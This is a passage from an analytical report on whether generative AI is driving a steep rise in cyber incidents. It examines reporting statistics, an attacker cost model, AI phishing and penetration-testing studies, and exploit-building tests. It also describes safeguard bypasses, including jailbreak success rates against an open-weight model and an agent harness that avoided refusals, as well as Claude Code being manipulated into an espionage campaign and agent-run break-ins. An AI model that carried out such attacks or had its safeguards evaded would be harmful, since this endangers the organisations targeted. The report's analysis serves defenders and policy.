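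If actual incidents rose fivefold while CERT-In's count rose 1.44-fold, the other three terms combined must have shrunk to 29 per cent of their 2024 level. CERT-In must then have missed about seven in ten of the incidents that it would have counted a year earlier. A loss that large in one year is not plausible at an agency that was extending its monitoring. A smaller loss is plausible, since Raheja said in August 2025 that false messages had become harder to recognise, and victims may not discover a break-in from late 2025 until well into 2026.

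Recorded incidents can also rise when actual incidents do not. If companies report a fifth of their incidents and a new law makes them report all of them, the recorded total rises fivefold. Better detection also raises the total, and the Press Information Bureau partly credits it for India's higher numbers, citing both "increasing challenges" and progress in "detection and reporting mechanisms".

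Double counting is another source of error, because a forensic firm, an insurer and a police force may all record the same break-in. Verizon removes victims' identities from its data and says it therefore cannot match records to particular well-known breaches, which must also make duplicates hard to find. Like under-reporting, double counting distorts a growth rate only if the share of duplicates changes, which can happen when new contributors are added.

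Figures for financial losses are even less reliable. The FBI recorded 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 with total losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 each. It warns that this is too low, because some victims report no loss and the figure normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs. In Verizon's sample, 31 per cent of ransomware victims paid a ransom, and the median payment was $139,875. If the same share of the FBI's complainants had each paid that amount, the ransoms alone would have come to about $157 million, nearly five times the recorded loss. This is only a rough comparison, because the FBI's victims may be smaller organisations than Verizon's, but it suggests that more complete reporting could multiply recorded losses several times over even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

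A handful of answers can also decide a survey's result. If one company in a survey of 1,000 reports a serious breach in the first year and five do in the second, scaling up to a country with a million companies gives a rise from 1,000 breaches to 5,000. But even if the true rate had stayed the same, six reports over the two years would split at least as unevenly as five to one, in either direction, about 22 per cent of the time by chance. Surveys of losses are even less reliable, because one respondent with an enormous loss, or one who carelessly adds a zero, can outweigh everybody else. Nothing links Raheja's figure to a survey, but security companies publish many surveys, and if the fivefold rise came from one, the raw numbers would need checking.

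### Where a fivefold rise could come from

Raheja may have meant that incidents were arriving five times as fast at the end of the year as at the start. Yearly totals understate such a rise because they include the quieter early months. If the rate of incidents was flat for one year and then grew exponentially over the next to *g* times its starting level, the second year's total would be (*g* − 1) / ln *g* times the first year's, where ln is the natural logarithm. For *g* = 5, this is about 2.5.

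On this reading, the British figures come close to a fivefold rise. A 2.29-fold rise in nationally significant incidents corresponds to a *g* of about 4.4, so the NCSC could have been seeing more than four times as many such incidents a month in August 2025 as in September 2024. This is the most favourable public evidence for Raheja's premise, but the 4.4 figure depends on the monthly rate having been flat in the previous year. If the rate was already climbing, *g* is smaller. CERT-In's 1.44-fold rise corresponds to a doubling at most, because its count was certainly growing in 2024.

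Some parts of Verizon's data also grew faster than the whole. Breaches involving a third party, such as a supplier, rose from 30 per cent of the 2025 edition's total to 48 per cent of a much larger total. Their number nearly tripled, from about 3,700 to 10,900, though the change in contributors inflates the increase. Employees' use of unauthorised AI services also quadrupled as a share of accidental leaks, and a company that had just begun to count it could record a fivefold rise in incidents.

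Verizon also tracked how many times scanning software found a known and actively exploited flaw in a sample with nearly the same number of organisations each year. The figure rose 1.78-fold, from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025, and 7.7-fold over the three years from 2022. Finding a flaw doesn't mean that anyone has broken in through it, but these findings add to a security team's work and could well contribute to an impression that security problems of every kind are multiplying.

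Automated web traffic grew faster than any of these. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that traffic from AI crawlers, which collect web pages for AI systems, was growing by 21 per cent a month, while traffic from human visitors was flat. At that rate, crawler traffic would rise almost tenfold in a year. Crawling is not an attack, but a company whose software flags unfamiliar automated visitors might see its alerts rise fivefold, and it would be right to link the rise to generative AI.

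A single company with few serious incidents can also see a fivefold rise by chance. If 1,000 companies each averaged two serious incidents a year, about 14 would have at least one in the first year and at least five times as many in the next, even if their underlying risk stayed the same. HPE is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise in its overall count, but it could explain one in its count of the worst cases. HPE's purchase of Juniper is a more likely explanation, and HPE could test it by comparing incidents in 2024 and 2025 on only the systems it monitored in both years.

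## How generative AI changes the cost of an attack

Incidents very probably did not rise fivefold in 2025, but they could still rise steeply if AI made attacks much cheaper. In tests from 2026, AI models broke into simulated company networks or found previously unknown flaws in widely used software for between $50 and $20,000 in computing costs. Most of the results came after Raheja spoke, and they are stronger evidence for his view that AI helps attackers than anything he is reported to have cited.

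A "cheaper" attack can mean one that takes less money, less skill or less time, and a tool can reduce one of these without reducing the others. A tool that only experts can operate may halve their costs without adding new attackers, and a tool that works twice as fast at twice the hourly price saves time but no money. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. This forecast is mainly about existing attackers rather than how many new ones will join them.

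### A model of the attacker's profit

A criminal who attacks for money can expect to earn roughly

profit = N × p × v − N × c − F

where N is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeed, v is the value of a success, c is the cost of each attempt, and F is a fixed cost that the attacker pays once, however many attempts follow. An attempt is worth making if p × v is greater than c, so the least valuable target worth attacking has a value of c / p. The attacker also needs enough targets to recover the fixed cost, which takes at least F / (p × v − c) attempts.

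A lower price per attempt reduces the variable cost of an attack (c). Skill mostly affects the fixed cost (F), because an attacker without it must spend months learning or pay somebody else. The attacker's speed limits the number of attempts (N).

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose a criminal writes a phishing message by hand for each target. Each message takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, so c is $5. An AI tool cuts c to 5 cents. One message in 1,000 succeeds in either case, and preparing a campaign against any one group costs $1,000. The minimum value that makes a target worth attacking falls from $5,000 to $50.

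| Invented group of targets | Messages (N) | Value of a success (v) | Profit at $5 a message | Profit at 5 cents a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance staff at large companies | 10,000 | $20,000 | $149,000 | $198,500 |
| Small businesses | 100,000 | $2,000 | −$301,000 | $194,000 |
| People with modest savings | 1,000,000 | $100 | −$4,901,000 | $49,000 |
| People with very little to steal | 1,000,000 | $20 | −$4,981,000 | −$31,000 |

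Large companies were already profitable to attack, and the criminal's profit from them rises by only a third. Small businesses and people with modest savings are the new victims. If the criminal attacks every profitable group, successful attacks rise from 10 to 1,110.

That 111-fold rise depends heavily on the invented group sizes. If each group had 10,000 members, successful attacks would only double, from 10 to 20, because attacking people with modest savings would no longer bring in enough to cover the fixed cost. More generally, suppose that the number of targets worth at least v is proportional to v^(−a), where a larger a means that small targets outnumber large ones by more. If fixed costs are negligible and p stays the same, making attempts a hundred times cheaper multiplies the number of worthwhile targets by 100^a, which is 10 if a is 0.5, about 20 if a is 0.65, and 100 if a is 1.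 A large enough fall in costs could therefore in principle produce the rise Raheja forecast, but his reported remarks give no basis for estimating a, and p may well fall as attempts multiply.

Speed matters separately from cost. At ten minutes each, a million messages would take one person about 83 years of full-time work, so the criminal could not reach all the people with modest savings even if the labour were free.

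Some costs come after a successful attack, such as moving stolen money without getting caught. If that work cost $60 per victim, the campaign against people with modest savings would lose $11,000 instead of making $49,000. A tool that only writes messages does not reduce this cost.

### Phishing

The best-known measurement of AI phishing comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024). The study divided 101 participants into four groups. Of those who received generic phishing emails, 12 per cent clicked the link. For spear phishing emails, which are tailored to each recipient, the click rate was 54 per cent when human experts wrote them, 54 per cent when an AI system wrote them alone, and 56 per cent when a person helped the AI. The system also collected information about the recipients, which was accurate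 and useful in 88 per cent of cases.

Each group had about 25 people, so chance could move either the AI's or the experts' rate by about 20 percentage points. Their tie is therefore much less exact than it looks. The gap between generic and tailored messages is far too large for chance to explain.

For an attacker who already employed experts, the experiment implies that AI lowers c and leaves p about the same. An attacker who could previously afford only generic messages gains more, because AI offers the success rate of a tailored message at close to the price of a generic one. The click rate was 4.5 times as high for the AI emails as for the generic ones. If p in the invented example rose by the same factor, the minimum value of a target worth attacking would fall from $50 to about $11. Attacking even the people with very little to steal would then make a profit of $39,000.

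A click is only an early step, though. The recipient may still not enter a password, and a second login check may make a stolen password useless. Criminals must also get their messages past mail filters and pay for web addresses and sending accounts, no matter how cheap the text is.

### Breaking into networks

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. The target was a large research university's computer science network, with about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals received $2,000 each and spent up to ten hours on the task. The researchers gave the same task to six existing AI agents and to their own software, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising language model assigns work to other models running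 at the same time. The professionals and the AI agents all had the access of an ordinary student.

The researchers scored each participant on the severity and technical difficulty of their valid findings. A version of ARTEMIS that used several companies' models came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. A version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 came seventh. The costs per finding below are rough calculations from ten hours of work, with the professionals' time priced at the average American salary for the job.

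| Participant | Rank | Valid findings | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 9 | $59 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7 | 6 | $18 | $30 |
| Professionals, on average | – | 6.9 | $60 | $87 |

The abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional. The variant that came second was a different one, and it cost almost exactly as much per hour as a person. At the end of 2025, then, AI offered either a large saving or performance near the top of the group, but not both.

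The computing cost also excludes labour. A researcher watched the agents throughout and could stop them. At $60 an hour, watching a full 16-hour run would cost $960, slightly more than the $944 in computing costs for the more expensive version. A criminal might skip the supervision but would still have to sort out the false findings, and nearly half of the cheaper version's submissions were invalid.

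The agents did have an advantage in speed. ARTEMIS could investigate up to eight leads at once, while one of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS handled graphical interfaces badly and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten people found.

The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study is a better guide to finding weaknesses than to exploiting them without being stopped. The sample was also too small for firm statistical conclusions, and the models dated from 2025.

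More recently, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10.

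AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the designers did not plant a route for the models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

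Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost between $10 and $11 an hour on the median figures, so the newer one was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner.

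Verizon's figures for the median ransom and the share of victims who pay suggest that a successful break-in brings in roughly $43,000. At $168 of computing per attempt, an attacker would then cover the computing costs if about one attempt in 260 succeeded, so those costs are unlikely to be the limiting factor.

The success rate against real companies is unknown. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways Zero Energy was easier to attack than a real company. It had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no passwords. The range was also smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search through but there were also fewer ways in. AISI regards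 the result as a minimum for what the models can do, because solving the range does not show their upper limit.

### Finding and exploiting flaws

Some attacks depend on a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Finding one used to take expertise that few people had, so the price of a new vulnerability is important to Raheja's claim that attackers use language models to write more sophisticated programs.

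*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic's researchers found with the model in about a month. They gave it a program's source code, asked it to find a security flaw, and ran many copies on different files. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely.

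The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the researchers' roughly 1,000 runs would succeed. Together, the runs cost just under $20,000, about 400 times as much, and that total is the better estimate of the cost for an attacker who wanted only that flaw. The search also produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means between 36 and 60, the average cost per finding was roughly $300 to $600.

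A search of FFmpeg, software that many services use to process video, cost about $10,000 and turned up several important vulnerabilities. The one that Carlini and colleagues describe in most detail had been in the code since 2010, but they thought it would be hard to turn into a working attack.

In 2026, AI improved most abruptly at that further step, building an exploit. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports 250 trials in which a model had to turn a known crash in the Firefox browser into a working exploit. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as Raheja's forecast, succeeded twice. Anthropic ran the test itself and removed some of Firefox's protections, so real attacks would be harder. In a separate case, Mythos Preview turned a known flaw into an exploit that gave full control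 of a Linux machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000.

These prices exclude human checking. Anthropic hired security professionals to validate the model's reports, and they agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they reviewed. Checking costs little for the type of memory error that Anthropic mostly looked for, because a standard tool confirms it automatically, but it may cost more for other flaws.

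Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). A security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs, which leaves users exposed during the patch gap, the time between the fix's publication and its reaching them. The model used such fixes to build working attacks on six successive versions of Firefox. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

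The researchers spent more than $100,000, mostly on preparation and preliminary tests. That averages at least $17,000 for each of the six versions, but an attacker who already had the set-up would pay only $1,000 for the next one. This is the difference between F and c in the profit model. Firefox now issues weekly updates, so keeping up with it for a year would cost about $52,000. One exploit can also work against many people. If 10,000 people visited the attacker's page before the update arrived, the computing cost would be 10 cents a visitor.

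The $1,000 price may not last, because the attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw, and Mozilla, Firefox's developer, has since repaired it. They spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google Chrome without success. Their test environment was offline, and no security team was looking for signs of an attack.

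Defenders benefit from the same fall in prices. Anthropic gave the companies and volunteers who maintain important software early access to Mythos Preview. After a month, its first partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Once defenders repair a flaw, attackers can no longer find it in an up-to-date system, however much they spend.

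### How much skill an attacker still needs

AISI grades short cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks (one to three years' experience) in late 2025, up from about 10 per cent in early 2024. Six months later, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six of the tasks that AISI thought would take an expert more than eight hours.

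AISI also estimated in February 2026 that the length of task models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold rise in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond that trend, but very few of AISI's tasks were long enough to test the newest models properly, so the recent pace is uncertain. A model that can do a six-hour task instead of a one-hour task can attempt attacks that were previously too long for it, but it does not make six times as many attacks. The growth in task length is therefore not direct support for a fivefold or twentyfold rise in incidents.

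Anthropic's staff provide more direct evidence about skill. Carlini and colleagues wrote that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. These engineers were not typical beginners, since they worked at an AI company with expert colleagues nearby.

Expertise still helped in the other experiments. Ament and colleagues tried to imitate an unsophisticated hacker, but such a hacker would probably struggle to build or pay for their test environment. When Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so the agent could do the technical work but had not known where to look. AI may therefore help a competent attacker more than a complete novice, at least when the novice has to set up the tools. Setup is less of an obstacle if somebody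 else packages the tools for sale or puts them online.

### Who can use the most capable models

These prices apply only to attackers who have access to a suitable model. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. OpenAI's public version has safeguards against dangerous requests, and a more permissive version is reserved for approved security professionals, so a criminal with an ordinary account could not simply repeat the Zero Energy test for $168.

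Safeguards can fail. In the ARTEMIS study, two existing agents refused the task, but ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals. Lin and colleagues attributed the difference to the software and instructions around the models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the NCSC has also warned that attackers get access through illegal resellers. A company that runs its own model can at least monitor customers, close accounts and improve its safeguards after an attack.

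It loses that control with an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Users can run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Even at 64 per cent, an attacker who could retry would need about 1.6 tries on average, which adds very little to the cost of an attack. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's researchers had a similar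 experience. They described their Firefox attacks as a security exercise and met no refusals from any company that hosted the model.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared the prices of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. That is not far from the hundredfold fall in the invented phishing example. But these tasks were easy for both models, and DeepSeek's model did worse than Opus 4.5 on the longer attack in The Last Ones. The saving was smaller for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested, which cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6.

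On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had that much earlier. In July, AISI had estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their estimates do not show that the gap has started to widen again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for AI ability in general, which suggests that open-weight models are somewhat further behind in cybersecurity than in other areas.

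Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a gap of six or seven months would put open-weight models of similar overall ability in October or November, within the year of Raheja's forecast. Fasano and colleagues judged in September that open-weight models were already comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the same gap would put an open-weight equivalent in May or June 2027, after the forecast year ends. Until then, criminals who want to attack networks as cheaply as GPT-6.2 Astra did in AISI's test would have to get around OpenAI's safeguards or get access to a restricted model.

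## What attackers have been seen doing with AI

Most attackers known to have used AI asked it for help with familiar tasks, especially writing malicious software (malware). A few let AI agents carry out most of a break-in. These cases support Raheja's view that AI helps attackers. But nobody has a reliable count of the incidents in which attackers used AI, let alone of those that would not have happened without it, so these cases don't show how much AI has added to the total.

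### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Anthropic can see what attackers ask its Claude models to do, information that their victims lack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations.

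The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The catalogue groups the techniques under 14 tactics, or aims, such as gaining access, avoiding detection and stealing data. They recorded 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics. An account can appear in several rows of this table.

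| What the account holder wanted AI to help with | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one computer to others in a network | 6.5% |

The 69 per cent represents 574 accounts, 560 of which were used to seek help with malware. Only 54 account holders used Claude to move through a network. Intruders usually have to do this before they can steal much or install ransomware widely, and they can't easily prepare for it because every network is different. Most account holders, then, used Claude for programming before an attack rather than for carrying it out.

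That began to change in the second six months. Requests about finding user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 per cent and requests about automated data theft by 6.2 per cent, while those about developing capabilities fell by 12 per cent and those about phishing by 8.6 per cent. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets this as attackers using AI deeper in their operations. The changes fit that interpretation but are small.

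In the study, the least skilled account holders used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic. A novice with AI can evidently attempt nearly as wide a range of techniques as an expert. The figures count what people used the model for, not how often they succeeded against a victim, so they don't show whether the novice's attempts work as well.

### The rise in risk scores

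Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the person appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm they wanted, and the actual or potential impact. Because these are added rather than multiplied, an account can receive a substantial score without a known victim. The researchers chose this method to notice dangerous cases early, and they caution that a score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

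The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Most of the change was probably from low to medium, since fewer than 1 per cent of the 793 actors in Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the full version of the breach report, had a high or critical rating. Anthropic had supplied 11 months of the data for that version. The comparison is rough because Verizon describes the ratings somewhat differently and Anthropic may have revised its method between the two publications.

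The way Anthropic selected the accounts could explain part of the rise. Its researchers chose the 832 from all the accounts it banned for such activity because these had enough detail to analyse. Somebody who asked one suspicious question and gave up would probably not be among them. Nor would an attacker who avoided detection, or one who ran an open-weight model on a private machine, where no AI company could see the requests. The proportion among all attackers could therefore be quite different from the 69 per cent in this sample.

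Better detection can also raise the share of risky accounts even if attackers have not changed. For each low-risk account, there were about 0.5 accounts of medium or higher risk in the first half and about 1.3 in the second. For detection alone to explain the rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching and documenting the riskier users relative to the others. That would be a large improvement in six months, so detection probably does not explain the whole rise, but Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed.

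Improvements in Claude may also have contributed. Part of the score is how much the model adds to the harm, so an attacker who made the same request in both halves of the year could have received better help, and a higher score, the second time. The danger would then have increased without any change in the attackers.

None of this measures the number of attacks. Guru and colleagues write that more actors are using AI for cyber operations, but their evidence is a rise in the share of riskier accounts among those Anthropic caught. If Anthropic had caught 300 people in the first half and 150 in the second, the same percentages would mean the number of riskier users fell from about 100 to 84. Even if the rise reflects a real change in attackers' behaviour, the share grew 1.7-fold, much less than the fivefold rise in incidents that Raheja described for roughly the same period.

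### Familiar techniques, done with AI

Verizon used its share of the data to test whether attackers were using AI to do new things or to do old things faster. The median attacker sought help with 15 techniques, and the most extreme cases involved 40 or 50. For each technique, Verizon counted the malware and hacking tools that MITRE's catalogue lists as performing it. A technique with few such tools is presumably rare or difficult.

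The median observation involved a technique that 55 existing tools could perform. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the 9,897 observations involved a technique with one known tool or none. Attackers were asking for custom versions of things they could already have downloaded or bought, which suggests that AI was saving them time or effort more than it was making new kinds of attack possible.

This test can miss new methods, because ATT&CK lists only those that somebody has already described. Researchers would have to file an entirely new method under the nearest heading or leave it out. Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides for itself what to do next. Such an agent combines steps in a new way, even if each step is familiar.

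Verizon also warned that its assessment "might be obsolete" by the time it was published. Its data from Anthropic end in February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model that proved much better at building exploits. The data are therefore a reasonable guide to what attackers were doing when Raheja spoke, but a poor one to the rest of the forecast year.

"More of the same" fits Raheja's point about volume better than his point about more sophisticated programs. A rise in volume would require cheaper versions of familiar attacks, but the data up to early 2026 offer little support for greater sophistication.

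If AI is increasing the volume of attacks, the effect would most likely show in phishing, which made up 44 per cent of the techniques for getting into a system that attackers sought AI's help with. Phishing was the way in for 16 per cent of breaches in both of the last two editions of Verizon's report. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations, although it could be doing so in fraud against individuals, which the report does not cover. However, a constant share is weak evidence for this, because phishing could have become more successful while other kinds of attack grew just as quickly.

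Malware collections also contain fewer real attacks than they seem to. McBroom works with Unit 42, the research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026) examined 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 were found on computers protected by the company's main monitoring product. About 97 per cent existed only on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files, and in sandboxes, isolated systems for running such files safely. Most were experiments, security tests or researchers' submissions.

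McBroom also found that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer, a finding in which the company has a commercial interest. The low number of real cases is more persuasive, since a company that sells protection would gain more from a high one. But 12 is probably too low as a count of AI-written malware. McBroom notes that AI changes how people write the code and not how it runs, so malware written by a model may look like any other and be left out of the collection.

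### Break-ins carried out by agents

The best-known exception to this pattern is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, into attacking organizations around the world, and compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The agent carried out most of the operation, from exploring networks to stealing data, and people intervened only at a few key moments. Verizon calls it the first documented state-sponsored espionage campaign executed largely by AI.

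The group used 30 techniques, and dozens of the medium-risk accounts in Anthropic's study each used about as many, but Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum score of 100. It scored higher mostly because of how it organised the work. Other attackers asked the model for a program and then used the program themselves, whereas this group built software that let the model act on its own findings. The number of attacks then depends less on how many hours an attacker can work.

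Unit 42 described several agent-run break-ins in the autumn of 2026. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a ransom attack in which agents explored a company's network, searched its source code and seized powerful credentials. This took less than 10 hours, while human teams would need an estimated two weeks. If two weeks means ten eight-hour days, the agents were at least eight times as fast. The attacker used more than 50 known techniques and needed no previously unknown flaw. The agents left the victim an 80-page report on the weaknesses they had exploited.

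In another campaign, with more victims, attackers used Cairn, an open-source framework for running AI agents, according to Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026). EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that human operators ran 25 operations in August and September against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or retrieved data at 10. People still had to start each operation, so "autonomous" in Unit 42's title describes the agents' work within it. This activity could be counted as one campaign, 25 operations or 10 incidents.

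*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), another Unit 42 report, shows the division of labour between people and AI agents most clearly. It describes agents that used standard tools to attack several types of computer system. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises that report's findings on more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. People gained the first access and chose the goals, for example telling an agent to look for the payment system. The agents then explored the network, collected passwords and moved to other machines. When one approach failed, they tried others.

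The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was, a 17-fold difference. That is close to the twentyfold rise Raheja forecasts, but issuing commands faster does not necessarily let an attacker complete 17 times as many attacks. Faisal reports that one campaign involved a little over 8,000 commands in 12 days, an average of about one every two minutes. The agent must have been idle for much of that time, perhaps while it waited for instructions.

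These cases show that agents can do to real organisations some of what AISI's models did on simulated networks. They are only the cases that one company investigated and chose to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how common such attacks are. A specialist at Unit 42 expects attackers to keep using AI to improve the existing stages of an attack rather than to create entirely new routes into systems, and sees fully autonomous attacks as still emerging.

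### How anyone can tell that an attack used AI

Anthropic knew that the espionage group had used AI because the group had used Anthropic's own model. Investigators who arrive after a break-in rarely have such direct evidence and must work from the files, logs and messages the attacker left behind.

In the ransom case, the attacker told Unit 42 during negotiations that they had used advanced AI models and agents. The attacker had a reason to exaggerate, so this claim alone would be weak evidence. But Cruz and colleagues also found notes that agents had passed to one another, scripts that a model had very probably written, and signs of simultaneous requests to several AI models. Together, these findings would be hard to explain without AI.

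In the campaigns of July to September 2026, the agents were recognisable by their style. They put headings between their commands and wrote unusually full comments, according to Faisal, and in more than half of the campaigns they left notes explaining their reasoning. Their speed was another clue, though an ordinary script can also issue commands quickly. An attacker could remove the comments or instruct the model not to write them, so investigators will tend to recognise AI only when attackers are careless.

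A phishing message may show no sign of whether AI wrote it. Its fluent English could come from a language model, a criminal who writes well or a genuine email that somebody copied, which is one reason the FBI's count of complaints involving AI may be too low. Searching malware for well-known AI product names could overcount AI use, because some malware, including some of McBroom's 405 samples, only impersonates AI brands.

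The agents that leave these traces also make it harder to identify the people using them. Investigators often link attacks to a group by finding the same code in several places. An agent can write new code for each victim, which removes that link, so police may be sure that a criminal used AI but have less idea who it was.

There is also no agreed threshold for calling an attack "AI-enabled". The term could cover both a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note and one who uses AI agents to run the whole break-in. As programmers and office workers come to use AI for most of their work, criminals presumably will too. The share of attacks that involve AI could then approach 100 per cent without any increase in the number of attacks.

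Raheja forecast a rise "due to" generative AI, so incidents that would have happened without it don't count towards that rise. Suppose attackers used AI in 400 of a year's 1,000 incidents, and 350 of those 400 would have happened anyway. AI was then involved in 40 per cent of incidents but raised the total by only about 5 per cent, from 950 to 1,000. The ransom attacker, for example, might have broken into the same company without AI but taken two weeks to do it. In that case, AI made the incident faster and perhaps more damaging but did not add to the count.

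### Verizon's 31 per cent and IBM's one in four

Despite these difficulties, news outlets have published precise figures for AI's share of breaches. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* has a headline stating that AI helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31 per cent of recent breaches. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) repeated the claim three days after Verizon released its report. Reuters' *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026) makes the same mistake.

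The 31 per cent is the share of breaches that began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, with or without AI. Stolen credentials, previously the most common way in, accounted for 13 per cent. Verizon did not estimate how many of the attackers had used AI. Misreading the 31 per cent as the share of AI attacks means counting roughly 6,200 of the 19,905 breaches in the sample as AI attacks, without any evidence about how the attackers worked.

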